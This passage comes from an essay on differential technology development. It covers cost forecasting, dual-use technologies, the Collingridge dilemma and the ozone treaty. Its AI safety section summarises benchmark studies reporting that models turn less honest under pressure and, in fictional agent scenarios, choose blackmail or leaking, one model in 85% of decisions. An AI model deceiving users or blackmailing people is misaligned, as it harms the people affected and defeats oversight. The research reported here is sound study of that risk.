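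To forecast τ years ahead, one estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and assumes that it will continue. The error then has two causes. New shocks accumulate over the τ years, which contributes K²τ to the variance. The estimate of the drift is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m, and applying the wrong drift for τ years multiplies this by τ². Together:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

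Suppose that a technology costs 100 today and that its cost has been falling by about 10% a year, so μ is −0.10. Farmer and Lafond's data suggest a K of about 0.10 for a technology improving at this rate. With 20 past yearly changes to learn from, the formula gives:

| Years ahead | Central forecast of cost | Approximate 95% range | Typical timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 37 to 100 | 2.5 years |
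| 10 | 37 | 17 to 80 | 3.9 years |
| 20 | 14 | 4 to 48 | 6.3 years |

The last column expresses the error in cost as years of progress. The technology's cost normally falls by 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale, so a standard deviation of 0.39 at ten years amounts to about four years. A forecaster could be nearly certain that the cost would fall by more than half within 20 years and still have only a rough idea of when it would reach a particular price. The true errors would be somewhat larger, because K is an estimate and Farmer and Lafond found that the shocks in successive years tend to be in the same direction.

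They also found that faster-falling costs are harder to predict, since K rises roughly in line with the rate of improvement. But in forecasts of when a cost will reach a given level, the faster fall mostly offsets the larger K. A technology whose cost falls five times as fast has a K about four times as large, so its typical timing error is about the same or slightly smaller.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from the data available at past dates and comparing the results with later costs. Across thousands of such forecasts for 53 technologies, the errors matched the theory well once the researchers allowed for the linked shocks. However, they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

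A smooth trend in cost can also hide jumps in the best performance available. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (October 2026), M'Hamdi and Jeong use about 1.74 million records of electronic components. They looked closely at 29 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips, and counted any year in which the best performance improved by more than about 26% as a substantial advance. In 77.8% of cases the advance was over within a single year. They then tried to forecast advances for 204 capabilities. Adding data on competition between manufacturers and on the mix of products for sale did not improve on forecasts based only on past best performance. Watching the market more closely may therefore give little extra warning of a jump, at least in electronics. M'Hamdi and Jeong did not test whether the same is true of AI models.

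### Experts against models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies. They took past expert estimates, generated forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws using data from various years, and checked both against the costs observed in 2019. The models' ranges contained the observed cost more often, and their central forecasts were closer to it. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is worrying because earlier expert ranges had missed more often.

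All the methods, including the models, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. One reason may be that a forecast of very fast progress sounds foolish. Experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, the researcher Gambhir told Quartz, even though solar power costs have fallen that fast. Fear of ridicule would explain the experts' errors but not the models'. The sample is also small. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from one author's research centre, cautions that the study covers one period and a set of correlated technologies. If a single cause, such as cheap manufacturing, lowered several costs at once, the six errors in the same direction are not independent evidence.

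Energy experts have also made the opposite mistake. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

### Forecasts of use and social effects

The evidence on social effects is much thinner, and a lot of it consists of anecdotes. Some of the best known are about the telephone. Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's patent for $100,000, an example that the economist Nathan Rosenberg gives in *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*. Bell himself did far better, describing in an 1878 letter to investors a central exchange connecting homes and businesses, and wires joining the exchanges of different cities. Both knew that the telephone worked, but they disagreed about what people would want it for. But historians remember these cases because the forecasts were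 strikingly right or wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such forecasts succeed.

People may also decline to use something that works. The economist John Kay notes that automated department stores, which were on Kahn and Wiener's list, are technically feasible but that people don't want them. Solar and wind power are a milder case. Their costs fell faster than experts forecast, but Quartz reports that adoption lagged behind because of politics and established energy companies, so a correct cost forecast would have given the wrong date for widespread use.

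Mullins's results come closest to a systematic comparison. Forecasts about the economy succeeded in 17 of 91 cases, or 18%, half the rate for technology. Many of them came from scenario exercises, one of the weaker methods, so the subject may not fully explain the low success rate. Still, anyone trying to foresee how a technology will affect employment or trade has to make economic forecasts as well as technological ones.

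### Forecasts about AI

Recent forecasts about AI avoid some of the faults of the older lists, because the forecasters gave probabilities for precisely defined events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The superforecasters gave an AI system about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. A single result cannot prove that the 2% estimate was unreasonable, since events given that probability should happen one time in fifty, but it counts heavily in favour of those who gave higher odds.

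Most experts in the institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk misjudged when a capability would arrive, and their forecast of its effects has yet to be tested. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests indicated that a model had already done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than they expected. It may take decades to find out whether this capability makes such an epidemic five times as likely, because the risk is so small.

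### Too slow or too fast

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late, and Mullins found the same. But an error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened. In Mullins's analysis, the events that experts had correctly foreseen happened about six years earlier than predicted on average, which makes the experts look too cautious. That average covers only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts she kept. The events in the others had not occurred, and most of those forecasts were presumably too optimistic.

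The direction of error seems to depend on the technology. Kay thinks someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much change in materials, transport, medicines and everyday life, and too little only in electronics. More recent forecasters underestimated progress in solar power and AI. So people may tend to underestimate progress in technologies that are improving exponentially and overestimate it in those that need a breakthrough or a large physical system. This pattern is tentative because it is drawn from a few well-known cases, and technologies can also get worse, as nuclear power's rising costs show.

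If a plan depends on the order in which technologies arrive, a forecasting error that shifts them all equally may do no harm. Suppose a danger is expected in year 20 and the protection against it in year 15. If both come five years early, the protection still arrives five years before the danger, though people have less time to prepare to use it. If only the danger comes five years early, or only the protection comes five years late, they arrive at the same time.

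If the errors are random and independent, and each date has a standard deviation of four years, the gap between the dates has a standard deviation of about 5.7 years. The protection has about an 81% chance of coming first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, for instance because both technologies depend on cheaper computing, the chance rises to about 89%. The order of two technologies is therefore easier to predict when they depend on the same inputs.

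Forecast errors are most harmful when a danger advances faster than expected and the protection against it advances more slowly. This might happen with AI-designed pathogens, since the danger depends partly on software, while vaccines need factories and clinical trials. Climate policy has been luckier, because solar power, a substitute for fossil fuels, became cheap faster than expected.

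## Technologies with mixed effects, and how sure one must be before acting

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques are too intermingled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought governments' attempts to keep military science apart from open science had worked for perhaps five years at a time, and he expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes him and replies that even a few years could be quite valuable if AI may soon transform society.

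That reply depends on people being able to tell which technologies to speed up and which to delay. DTD gives no guidance on technologies that are both dangerous and protective.

### Why some technologies are hard to sort

There are at least four reasons why people struggle to classify a technology, and they call for different responses.

Some technologies can be used for both attack and defense. Nuclear missiles that could survive a surprise attack allow a country to devastate another, but their purpose is to deter attacks. Nielsen thinks whether they are mainly offensive or defensive may depend on the country's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, and how easily it could use the missiles to strike first. Engineers cannot improve the deterrent without improving the weapon, so any protection has to come from rules about its use.

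In other cases the effect depends on who gets the technology first. A vaccine protects people if everyone has it, but a state that secretly vaccinated its own population could then release the disease. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield raised a similar worry, because many analysts thought that a United States safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. Bostrom allowed for this in 2002 by treating advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral unless "countries we identify as responsible" make them. This exception helps only if people agree on which countries are responsible.

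People also disagree about values. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default and notes that many see it as a tool of tyranny. Part of this disagreement is factual, and evidence about what surveillance prevents could narrow it. But two people who agreed on all the facts might still differ on how much liberty to give up for safety. Sandberg similarly says that human enhancement is hard to evaluate because people disagree about what would count as an improvement.

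Lastly, it may be impossible to develop a protective technology until the dangerous one exists. AI companies often argue that they must build more capable systems to learn how to make them safe. If they are right, delaying those systems delays the safety work equally, and the protective lead stays the same. Nielsen accepts this argument for aligning a particular system, but objects that the same work is likely to lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned. The problem isn't universal, though. Work on quantum-resistant encryption, for example, does not have to wait for a powerful quantum computer.

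Nielsen has found that well-informed people often think it is obvious whether a technology is defensive or offensive, but disagree about which it is. Some tell him that brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help people keep up with advanced AI. Others find them obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to influence people's thoughts. This disagreement worries him because funders increasingly support work they regard as differential technology development, and they could make things worse if they misjudge a technology.

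He reaches only two partial conclusions: he should look for a better category, and people should use this one with caution. He wants diverse, independent evaluators to regularly reassess whether a line of work still counts as DTD, and he wonders whether prediction markets could help. He has not given up on the idea. He now thinks it at least plausible that developing protective technologies will require superintelligence, and this prospect unsettles him.

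### AI safety research as a hard case

Even AI safety research may have mixed effects. Sandberg calls the DTD approach to it "very clear", since disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. But Nielsen and many others have argued that some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence.

Much of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general arguments about training on human preferences. Defenders of such training say that alignment means making a system easier to direct towards a chosen goal, which is different from making it more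 capable. Critics reply that people prefer competent answers, so training a model to please them also trains it to be competent.

The available evidence doesn't settle this. Ren and colleagues found that chat models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well conversations match human preferences, closely tracked general capability. This supports the critics' view that the two are hard to separate. But some of the best base models, which had not been further trained to act as chatbots, outscored many chat models. Good scores therefore seem to depend heavily on the underlying model, which makes it less likely that RLHF was responsible for most of the progress.

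Settling the dispute would require knowing how much later comparably useful chatbots and safety research would have come without RLHF. If RLHF brought capable products forward by one year and the methods for controlling them by two, it improved the protective lead by a year, even though it also brought the danger forward. If those numbers were reversed, it reduced the lead by a year. So even if the critics are right that RLHF sped up products, it may not have been a mistake.

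Ren and colleagues studied a more measurable question, whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and reasoning, into a single capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark.

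| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Matching human preferences (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The first three benchmarks in the table correlated with capability at least as strongly as ordinary capability tests correlated with one another, which was 67.5% on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better scores and present them as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

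A high correlation suggests that a problem will shrink as models improve, so work on it may have a small counterfactual shift. That makes the work less useful but not harmful. This finding doesn't show that safety research is really capability research, though it is sometimes read that way. Some of the benchmarks also have legitimate uses that a comparison between models cannot capture. For example, Ren and colleagues count GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, as a capability test in disguise. But its creators wanted it for experiments on whether people can get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do, where the model's own score is not the main result.

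The study also found that similar-sounding benchmarks can give very different results, which is more awkward for DTD. Two measures of whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 20% and 96%. Ren and colleagues conclude that intuition is a poor guide to which safety work is distinct from capability. They did not test this by asking researchers to predict the correlations, but they do show that there are plausible arguments on both sides in almost every area.

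Later studies mostly support the view that good behaviour does not come automatically with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more facts but be less honest, with a correlation of −60% between computing power and honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to act dangerously, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between models' safety and users' ratings of their general quality.

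Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give reasons to distrust any single figure of this kind. In up to 21 models from 2024–25, scores on two knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40 models. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off strongly against each other in seven models (a correlation of −0.64) but not in 18 (+0.02).

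They also found that on one benchmark, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents, always answering "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models. The problem is probably not isolated, since Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant shortcomings. A funder who judged safety research by one such score could easily back the wrong project.

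Some evidence suggests that developers can improve safety separately from capability. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI agents, training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who developed them. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions, while o3-mini did so in 1%. These results don't prove that the developers' safety work caused the differences, but we would expect such results if safety depends partly on choices that developers can change.

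### Whether faster science favours defence

If nobody can sort technologies reliably, one alternative is to speed up all of them and hope that protection benefits more. Clancy gives a simple model, with engineered viruses in mind, in which protection does benefit more. He argues that new technologies are expensive at first, so large organisations get them years before small groups do. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so those who do will usually be in small groups.

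In the model, the stock of technological capabilities grows by a fraction g each year. A share s of them is defensive and a share o is offensive. Large organisations can use a new capability immediately, everyone else has to wait T years, and only small groups attack. If large organisations start with A₀ capabilities, then after t years

large organisations have A₀(1 + g)^t,

small groups have A₀(1 + g)^(t − T).

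Multiplying the first by s and the second by o, and then dividing, gives

defensive capabilities / offensive capabilities = (s/o)(1 + g)^T.

The ratio rises with g. Faster science makes the large organisations' T-year head start worth more, because more discoveries fit into it. This is true even if science produces far more offensive capabilities than defensive ones.

Clancy also considers what happens if AI gives small groups early access to a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. The ratio then becomes

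(s/o) / [(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x].

Faster science still helps as long as x is below 1, but it helps less as x rises. The table shows the ratio for two rates of growth, assuming that science produces defensive and offensive capabilities equally often (s = o):

| Small groups' access to new capabilities | g = 3% | g = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 1.34 | 1.63 |
| Half of the gap closed by AI, the rest after 10 years | 1.15 | 1.24 |
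| After 5 years | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Immediately | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model's result doesn't hold if faster science also shortens the wait. Going from 3% growth and a ten-year wait to 5% growth and a five-year wait lowers the ratio from 1.34 to 1.28. Nor does it hold if the attacker is a government with a secret weapons programme, since a government gets new capabilities as early as the defenders do. The last row of the table then applies, and faster science doesn't change the ratio.

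A better ratio may not mean less danger either. With a ten-year wait, raising growth from 3% to 5% gives small groups about 47% more offensive capabilities after 30 years than they would have had at 3%. If one unstoppable virus is enough for a catastrophe, the number of defences against other viruses matters little. The model also treats a defence as ready as soon as a large organisation can develop it, but a vaccine has to go through trials and reach people. And if scientific growth returns to its old rate, the ratio falls back to its old level T years later.

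Clancy was surprised to find that the possible safety benefits of better science hardly affected his results. As a rough guess, he assumed that a year's worth of better science would cut the yearly risk from engineered pandemics by 0.26%, about as much as science cuts ordinary mortality in a year. But the same progress would bring the dangerous period forward by a year. He calculated that the yearly extinction risk would have to fall by about 2% to make up for this, roughly eight times as much as he assumed. He still thinks faster science is probably good, mainly because it makes people healthier and richer. These benefits are a reasonable case for funding science, but they don't justify treating science in general as a protective technology.

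### Judging applications instead of fields

A more promising reply to the sorting problem is to classify narrower technologies. "Biotechnology" is too broad to classify usefully, but software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences can be classified. Sandberg thinks DTD works best when a protective technology mainly has direct effects, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often mixed. Results on the safety benchmarks suggest that the categories may have to be very narrow. Resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to older kinds of misleading text both belong to "adversarial robustness", but jailbreak resistance correlated negatively with capability, while resistance to the older kinds mostly had a high positive correlation.

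Narrowing the question helps most when one field contains separable tools, but it doesn't remove the other causes of mixed effects. Even a technique as narrow as making an AI model harder to jailbreak would also help a dictator stop dissidents from subverting censorship software.

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three conditions in 2008 for judging whether a technology is likely to solve a social problem. As Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes them, the conditions are:

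1. The technology itself largely contains the link between cause and effect.
2. People can assess its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three. A vaccine acts on almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system. Its success is hard to dispute, and researchers have been improving the same basic tool for more than two centuries. Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccines with teaching children to read, where no method has achieved lasting dominance and there is no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective even over a century.

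Sandberg applies these conditions to DTD, and they help with some hard cases. A missile shield acts directly on missiles, but it is meant to solve the problem of nuclear war, which also depends on how the other side reacts. It therefore fails the first condition even if every interceptor works. Quantum-resistant encryption meets the conditions much better, because it replaces the part that a quantum computer would break, and cryptographers already have a standard practice of publishing designs and trying to attack them.

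Some AI safety research meets Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions, and some doesn't. Removing a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons acts fairly directly on one danger, and researchers can test whether the knowledge is still there. Work on making AI systems share human values has no agreed test and no standard core. Where the conditions aren't met, Sarewitz and Nelson advise treating research as a way of gaining fundamental knowledge, with a significant chance of failure and success possible only in the long term. That is a fair description of much alignment research. It isn't a reason to stop funding the research, but a plan should not depend on its being finished by a particular date.

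The conditions were designed to predict whether a fix will work, so they are of little use for predicting misuse. A method for making vaccines could meet all three and still help a state protect its own soldiers from a disease it planned to release. A funder also has to consider how bad it would be to misjudge whether a technology will do more good than harm.

### How sure one must be

Suppose that someone is considering an intervention, such as funding a defence or delaying a dangerous technology. Let p be the probability that it changes risk in the intended direction. If it does, the benefit is B. If it has the opposite effect, the harm is H. The cost is C either way. The intervention is worthwhile on average if

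pB > (1 − p)H + C.

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(B + H) > H + C, so the probability has to exceed

(H + C)/(B + H).

If B = 10, H = 10 and C = 1, the threshold is 11/20, or 55%. If H is only 2, the threshold falls to 3/12, or 25%. So someone can be right to try an intervention they think is more likely to backfire than to help, if backfiring would do little damage.

This is the main reason why boosting protection often needs less certainty than delaying a danger. If a government delays a technology that turns out to be harmless, people lose whatever the technology would have given them in the meantime. If it funds a defence against a threat that never appears, it has mostly just wasted money. But the difference comes from the size of H and C, and there are cases where it goes the other way:

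| Intervention | B | H | C | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a widely useful technology | 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
| Boost a defence with few other uses | 10 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Boost the same defence at a much higher cost | 10 | 2 | 5 | 58% |
| Boost a "defence" that could greatly help attackers | 10 | 30 | 1 | 78% |
| Delay a technology that few people want | 10 | 1 | 1 | 18% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why speeding up good technologies is not always the cautious option. Research that makes AI models both safer and much more capable may belong in the fourth row, while removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model is closer to the second. Delaying human reproductive cloning would be close to the last row because, as Sandberg notes, there is very little demand for cloning.

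An intervention with a low threshold also isn't necessarily the best one available. At p = 60%, the defence in the second row has an expected value of 6 − 0.8 − 1 = 4.2, compared with 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 for the delay in the first. If the delay would prevent three times as much harm (B = 30), its expected value rises to 13 and it becomes the better choice, even though its threshold (28%) is still slightly higher than the defence's.

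The rule is a little too strict for projects that might fail harmlessly, because it treats every failure as harmful. If there is a 30% chance that the defence in the second row has no effect, the required probability of success falls from 25% to 20%. Following Nielsen's advice to keep reassessing can also lower the threshold. If regular reviews would allow a government to end a mistaken delay early and halve the harm, the threshold in the first row would fall from 55% to 40%. But the rule is reliable only if the estimate of p is unbiased. When many funders decide separately, the most optimistic may act because they have overestimated p (the unilateralist's curse).

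The rule is least helpful when H could be enormous. Clancy puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%. He multiplies a 25% chance that biosecurity experts, rather than the less worried superforecasters, are right about the danger by a 50% chance that the pace of science can still matter and a 50% chance that faster science wouldn't itself reduce the risk. That leaves p at about 94%. Ignoring the cost, even a p that high justifies faster science only if the harm in the bad case is less than about 15 times the benefit in the good one.

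Whether pausing science is worthwhile depends largely on the value of the long-run future. In Clancy's model, using the experts' forecasts, a one-year pause is worthwhile if the future beyond the present era is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's current welfare. Using the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is roughly 20,000 to 100,000 years. Clancy does not combine these numbers into a single verdict because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals. This is sensible for most research grants, which have little to do with engineered viruses, but less helpful for the few that involve them, because the same grant may affect both goals.

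## Knowing too late to act: the Collingridge dilemma

A funder who waits for evidence strong enough to justify acting may find that acting has become much more expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this problem famous in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people cannot know enough early on about the harm a technology will do to justify restricting it, and that once the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

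Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. While a technology is new, people can control it fairly easily.
2. At that stage they do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it.
3. As its use spreads it becomes embedded, and control becomes costly and slow.
4. The harms become clear only after this has happened.
5. So people rarely have the knowledge and the control at the same time.

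DTD requires people to understand a technology's effects while they can still change its course. Let K be the date when they know enough to justify acting, and E the date after which acting is no longer worthwhile. The window for control is then E − K. If a technology is embedded by year 20 and its harm becomes clear in year 30, people are ten years too late.

Both dates depend on what people do. Research into hazards can make K earlier, and a cheap substitute can make E later. K also depends on the intervention, since a cheap and harmless precaution needs less certainty than a ban. Control that is "costly and slow" may still be possible. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* also qualifies the dilemma, describing the conditions for knowledge and for control as "often in tension" and noting that Collingridge based his dilemma on a normal sequence of events. Some technologies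 may not follow that sequence.

### What makes a technology hard to change

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, became hard to replace, partly because their users had invested in equipment designed around them. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, notes that one possible replacement was unsuitable for refrigeration because its physical properties were so different that firms would have had to change their equipment and processes. Other industries had also come to depend on CFCs. Electronics companies cleaned microchips with them, and drug companies used them to propel some medicines out of inhalers.

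The manufacturers organised to defend their market. According to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), their trade group argued that the science was uncertain, and industry representatives told Congress that a ban would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs. Laws and habits, like investment, can make a technology hard to change. The think tank Demos Helsinki cites the internet as an example of how early choices can harden into norms, market positions or regulation before anyone understands their wider effects.

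Collingridge thought large technologies were especially hard to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that he looked for long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in cases including nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. These features lower the cost of running such projects at full scale, but they also make mistakes expensive.

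Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which a technology becomes embedded because planners are trying to be careful. Energy planners who fear a shortage forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast. The planners conclude that they were right to build, and a smaller or more varied system looks too risky to try.

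### How far the premises hold

The claim that people cannot know a technology's harms early is too strong. Physicists could foresee the destructive power of nuclear weapons before anyone built one, and experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, decades before its use peaked. The petrol case is also a problem for Collingridge because people knew of the harms while the technology was fairly new and still didn't control it.

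A technology can be hard to redirect even before many people use it. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's view that competition between firms or countries can narrow the options. Rivals may be so convinced that a technology is the future that they compete only to perfect it and stop looking at alternatives.

Controlling a technology late is sometimes easy. In 1977, almost half a century after CFCs came into use, the US Congress passed a ban on CFC aerosol sprays that took effect the following year. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries brought in bans in 1978. People could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants at almost no cost. Replacing CFCs in air conditioning was harder because it required new chemicals. A technology can therefore be deeply embedded in one use and hardly at all in another, so it makes sense to assess E separately for each use.

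### The ozone case

CFCs were themselves designed as substitutes for early refrigerants, which were toxic or flammable. Manufacturers began selling them for refrigerators in 1928. Because CFCs were cheap, stable, and harmless to people nearby, companies went on to use them in foams, air conditioners, aerosols, solvents and fire protection.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how CFCs could destroy ozone. As *Instantaneous Clear Sky Radiative Forcings of Halogenated Gases* (2023) explains, the molecules can rise to the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine is a catalyst, so it destroys ozone without being used up. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

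46 years passed between the first commercial use of CFCs and the first warning, and for another 13 years governments did little beyond restricting aerosols. In 1975 Du Pont, one of the largest manufacturers, said it would give up CFCs only if scientists around the world agreed that there was a problem and regulators acted. Third Bit presumes that the company thought this would never happen. Some manufacturers started research on substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and there was little sign that any government would force customers to buy them. American industry had also just blocked a proposal to freeze the remaining uses.

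In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. Scientists did not attribute the Antarctic "hole" to CFCs until March 1988, so governments agreed to the cut before scientists had settled the most important question about cause. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban and added other chemicals. Within a decade of the protocol, production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%.

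### What the Montreal Protocol did to research

People disagree about why the treaty worked. One common account is that industry already had substitutes, so governments were only agreeing to something that would have happened anyway. If so, we can learn little from the case about late intervention.

Dugoua tested this by counting patents and articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She searched US patents and Elsevier's scientific journals, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had the trend most similar to that of the 14 molecules before 1987.

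Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the substitutes:

effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

S is the average yearly number of documents per substitute, H is the same average for the pollutants, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the protocol. The subtraction removes the effects of anything that influenced chemical research in general, such as an economic boom.

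| | Patents | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average per substitute before the protocol | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Extra per substitute per year | 21 | 13 |
| Increase, main method | almost 400% | 576% |
| Increase, all substitutes counted as one | about 135% | about 177% |

The last row is probably the better guide, because over a third of the patents mention more than one substitute and the main method counts each of these several times. That method gives 21 extra patents a year for each of 14 molecules, or 294 in total. When Dugoua counted each patent once and compared the total with patents for a weighted mix of pollutants that had followed the same path before 1987, she found 84 extra patents a year. That is still more than double the number expected without the protocol.

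She also looked for signs that firms had been keeping finished substitutes secret. If they had, patents would be expected to surge as soon as the treaty created a market, but the monthly counts rose only gradually. Du Pont and Allied, the two most active firms, did file some influential patents within weeks, so they probably had a head start on a few techniques. But 87% of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents.

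The study separates the effect of the treaty from that of the science less clearly. The Antarctic discoveries came in the same few years and may have led firms to expect regulation with or without a treaty. Comparing CFC substitutes with pollutants unrelated to ozone does not remove this effect. Dugoua's results make it unlikely that consumers were the main cause, because patenting also rose sharply for almost all of the six substitutes that consumers never encountered. Her estimate also includes the effects of everything that followed the signing, including later amendments and national laws.

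A count of patents also does not measure how much earlier the substitutes arrived than they would have without a binding limit on CFCs, which is what matters for DTD. They probably arrived much earlier, because manufacturers had abandoned the research in 1981 when they saw no market for the results, and the limit created one.

Dugoua thinks the modest first target contributed to the success. She argues that complying with a cheap treaty can make the next one cheaper. This is her reply to economists who had argued that countries sign environmental treaties only when complying is cheap, in which case the treaty changes little. Suppose the easy half of a phase-out costs 20, the hard half costs 80, and each half is worth 40. Governments would reject a full ban, which costs 100 and is worth 80, but they would accept the easy half. If firms then learn enough to lower the cost of the hard half to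 30, governments will accept that too. Collingridge expected control to become more costly over time, but in this case it became cheaper once a binding rule had given firms a reason to work on the problem.

### Whether acting late can work elsewhere

The ozone case supports Sandbrink and colleagues' claim that DTD may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. CFCs had been in use for 59 years when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, but the chemicals that would replace them were still at an early stage. DTD has an advantage over ordinary regulation here, because when a technology is too embedded to change directly, people may still be able to steer the development of its replacement.

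However, the ozone case may be close to the best one could hope for. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025) consider nine processes that keep the Earth system stable, and call the ozone layer the only one that humans have endangered and then begun to restore. They give some of the credit to consumer boycotts. Worry about its public image did lead Du Pont to take CFCs out of its sprays, but Dugoua's data show little sign that this stimulated research on the replacements that were harder to develop.

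The most important advantage in the ozone case was that the damage was gradual and the ozone layer can recover. Protective measures came decades after CFCs, but every tonne of CFCs that companies did not release still helped. Measures that late would not help against an engineered pandemic.

Chemists also knew where to look for substitutes. A good one had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine, and they had known of suitable molecules for decades. CFC-12, for example, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. The remaining work on toxicity, manufacturing and equipment was difficult but fairly predictable.

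The companies with the most to lose from phasing out CFCs could also gain from it. CFCs brought in only about 2% of Du Pont's revenue, and firms with many CFC patents tended to get many patents on the substitutes too. An oil company facing competition from solar power is in a weaker position, because most of its assets and expertise are in oil. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a firm could not easily escape the rules by moving production abroad.

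The agreement also owed something to luck. Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled members of his own administration and approved it. During the negotiations, the presidency of the European Community passed from the United Kingdom, the agreement's main European opponent, to supporters of controls.

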